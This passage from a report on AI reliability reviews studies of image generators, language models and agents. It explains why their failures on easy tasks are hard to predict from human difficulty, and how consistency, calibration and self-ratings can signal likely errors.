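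Changing a law of nature causes a much larger drop. In another test by Lei and colleagues, prompts described a world with an altered law and stated what the result should look like. The open-weight generators scored 0.74 to 0.88 on ordinary versions of the scenes but only 0.29 to 0.44 on the altered ones. The scores of four commercial generators, which were not part of the test on rare pairs, fell from at least 0.91 to between 0.63 and 0.67.

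Familiar associations probably cause only part of this larger drop. When Lei and colleagues replaced the names of important objects or attributes with descriptions, to avoid triggering the usual picture, scores on the altered scenes rose by only 0.01 to 0.09. The generators also had trouble with simple symbolic pictures that followed ordinary rules, such as gravity pulling downward, and the best scored 0.61. Changing the rules in these pictures lowered FLUX.2-dev's score only from 0.53 to 0.52, so its main difficulty was following any rule, ordinary or changed.

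## Predicting failures from how hard a task is for people

Many of the failures described so far would surprise a user because a child can do the same tasks, such as counting a dog's legs or drawing a clock at a quarter past seven. People usually decide how far to trust someone by how hard the task is, and assume that an accountant who can value a company can also add up a restaurant bill. If this worked for AI models, users could accept answers to easy requests unchecked and focus on checking the hard ones.

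### No error-free level of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this assumption in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They studied the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families, all now old. The models tended to be less accurate on tasks that people consider hard. But they also made mistakes on simple tasks, so there was no "safe zone" where a user could skip checking, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. Newer models in these families had improved mainly on hard tasks, which made their remaining failures on easy ones harder to anticipate.

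Newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid answering. People tend to avoid answering more often as problems get harder, but the models did not. Prompt wordings that worked well on complex tasks could produce wrong answers on simple ones.

Users may not catch these errors when they check the answers. The people who checked answers in the study could tell which tasks were hard, yet they often accepted wrong answers to the hard ones, even when they had the option of saying they weren't sure.

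The newer models also got more of the hard tasks right, so whether they were less reliable overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The same is true of the choice between Claude Fable 5.1 and the more cautious Gemini 4 Carbon.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problems persisted, but because they were selected, they can't establish how common the problems were.

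### Elementary tasks for the models of 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, without tools, on 544 simple prompts. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original, typically in about a minute.

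The researchers ran every prompt six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from the six would all be right. With five right answers out of six, that chance is 5/15, or a third. Multiplying these chances for the four prompts in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The last column below shows what that chance would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

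| Model | Single answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Errors cluster on particular prompts. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors come from about 11 prompts that it nearly always gets wrong, so asking again would rarely reveal the errors. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the third column comes from prompts that a model missed every time, and half from prompts on which its answers varied.

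These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed in mid-2026. Most of the 18 models came out later, and their results suggest that the 2024 pattern has changed. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right far more often than Fable 5.1, which did so 49.7% of the time. Newer models are therefore improving on easy tasks too, but none is reliable enough for a user to stop checking its answers.

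The models also failed on different kinds of tasks from people. People were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%), measured before the researchers removed the prompts that people found hardest. On the final prompts, models scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The human and model scores come from different sets of prompts, but the five models used to select the prompts showed the same order on the full set.

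The number of people who solved a prompt was no better at predicting whether models would get it right. Models got 89% of the original prompts right when all four people had solved them and 93% when only three had. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because results from four people can barely distinguish an easy prompt from a very easy one. If every prompt were equally hard and each person had an 87% chance of solving it, chance alone would produce about the same split as the one observed between prompts solved by three people and prompts solved by four.

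Success on one example is also weak evidence of success on the next. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of the families of four prompts, hardly more than the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four were unrelated. Different models, however, often failed on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11. Comparing two models' answers can therefore miss some errors.

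Many of the wrong answers would be hard to spot. A judge model classified the answer as off by one or wrong in a single element in 40% of the failed cases. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge found less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order. Neither judge looked at correct answers, so it isn't clear whether the models hedge more when they are wrong.

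### When human difficulty is a useful guide

When tasks range from easy to very hard, their difficulty for people is a better predictor of whether AI will fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles that people failed to solve in all three attempts and 46.8% of those that people solved in all three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that people never solved, so a task being hard for people is a poor reason to assume that a strong model will fail.

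*HUME* (2025) found a moderate rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. Tasks that are harder for people therefore tend to be harder for models, but there can be many exceptions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, 83% of people found the word "loll", but models missed it 98% of the time. The models were more similar to one another in which puzzles they had trouble with than any of them was to people.

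Disagreement among people can also have causes that don't affect a model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of models that grade short school answers, found that agreement between human graders did not predict how well models graded. Human graders may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, while a model may misgrade an answer because of a child's spelling.

### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

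A user who can't predict failures from a task's difficulty might instead rely on a model's record. That record has to include more than average accuracy, as the example of Models A and B at the start of the report showed. Rabanser and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability in 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models worked as agents on GAIA, a test that involves web research and files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

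- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- *Robustness* is the share of accuracy that remains after a change. The researchers reworded requests, renamed data fields and made tools fail 20% of the time.
- *Predictability* concerns the confidence score, from 0 to 100, that an agent gives after finishing a task.
- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, with how serious the violations are.

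Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which tasks to check.

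The table shows three models' τ-bench results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has corrected an earlier error in the consistency scores. All scores except the percentages run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
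| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while consistency barely rose. The test has only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but the consistency scores exactly match what three runs would give if results were mixed on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would then have mixed results on just one fewer task than GPT-5.2. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for robustness to rewording needs to be read alongside its accuracy, because a model that usually fails has little accuracy to lose.

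Calibration and safety improved noticeably across all 15 models. Most agents handled failing tools and renamed fields well, but some remained sensitive to rewording. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some recent models. On Princeton's GAIA leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for consistency of outcomes, so at least two in five tasks had mixed results. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of attempting a task.

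The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, so ordinary use may be less consistent than these figures suggest. They also used only one software setup per test, and other setups could give different results. A language model judged the rule violations.

Two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in answer to the objection that reliability will take care of itself as accuracy rises. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Figures collected by arachnemag in *AI's Reliability Gap* illustrate the difference. GPT-5.5 Pro got about 78% of tax tasks right on a single attempt and 29% right on all five attempts, which is what random errors would produce. On a banking test, GPT-5.5 got about 37% of tasks right on a single attempt and 21%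 right four times in a row, compared with the 2% that random errors would produce. Users could therefore learn which banking tasks to trust the model with. The tax results show no such pattern, but they wouldn't be evidence either way if the test's designers calculated the 29% from the 78%.

High accuracy can hide complete failures. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested 12 models on medical assessment and found that several made no errors whenever they finished the task but failed entirely on at least one of three runs.

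Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone, because a person reviews an assistant's work. This depends on the reviewer catching errors, and the checkers in the 2024 study often missed them.

### Self-ratings and features of the task

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for better signs of likely error than a model's stated confidence in *Beyond Confidence*. They had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then give ratings from 1 to 10, including for their confidence, their ability and the effort the question required. These ratings are useful if they predict errors, whether or not they describe what happened inside the model.

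For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On this measure, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of model and the difficulty of the tasks. That margin overstates the benefit for a user, because the researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results. A high effort rating was the most useful warning on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts.

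The ratings kept most of their predictive value after outside ratings of task difficulty were accounted for, so they contain information that a fixed difficulty level doesn't. But models differ in whether they act on it. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to answer every hard question, it was right on 28.2% of them. When it could decline after considering the effort required, it was right on 39.4% of the questions it answered, compared with 35.2% when it considered its confidence instead. Considering effort raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy only from 52.4% to 53.0%.

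A model's confidence may also mispredict failures in the same way that human difficulty ratings do. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that simple classifiers could recover human difficulty ratings for contest mathematics from models' internal states, with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. For difficulty ratings based on how models performed on school mathematics, the best correlation was 0.58. The two sets of problems differ, so these correlations are not directly comparable. But if a model's confidence draws on the same internal information, it could be too high on tasks that are easy for people but hard for models.

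Task features avoid this problem because they describe what the task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated questions on 18 scales of demand and compared the ratings with the ability profiles of 15 models. The comparison predicted success on individual questions better than predictors based on text embeddings (numerical summaries of the wording) or fine-tuned models, especially on new kinds of task. The study used different questions from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, so the results don't establish whether task features or self-ratings predict failure better.

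The features are probably the better starting point for a user deciding whether to trust a model with a request, because the user can see them before the model answers. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Someone who wants a model to count the keys on a crowded ring should therefore expect mistakes, even if the count looks easy and the answer sounds confident.
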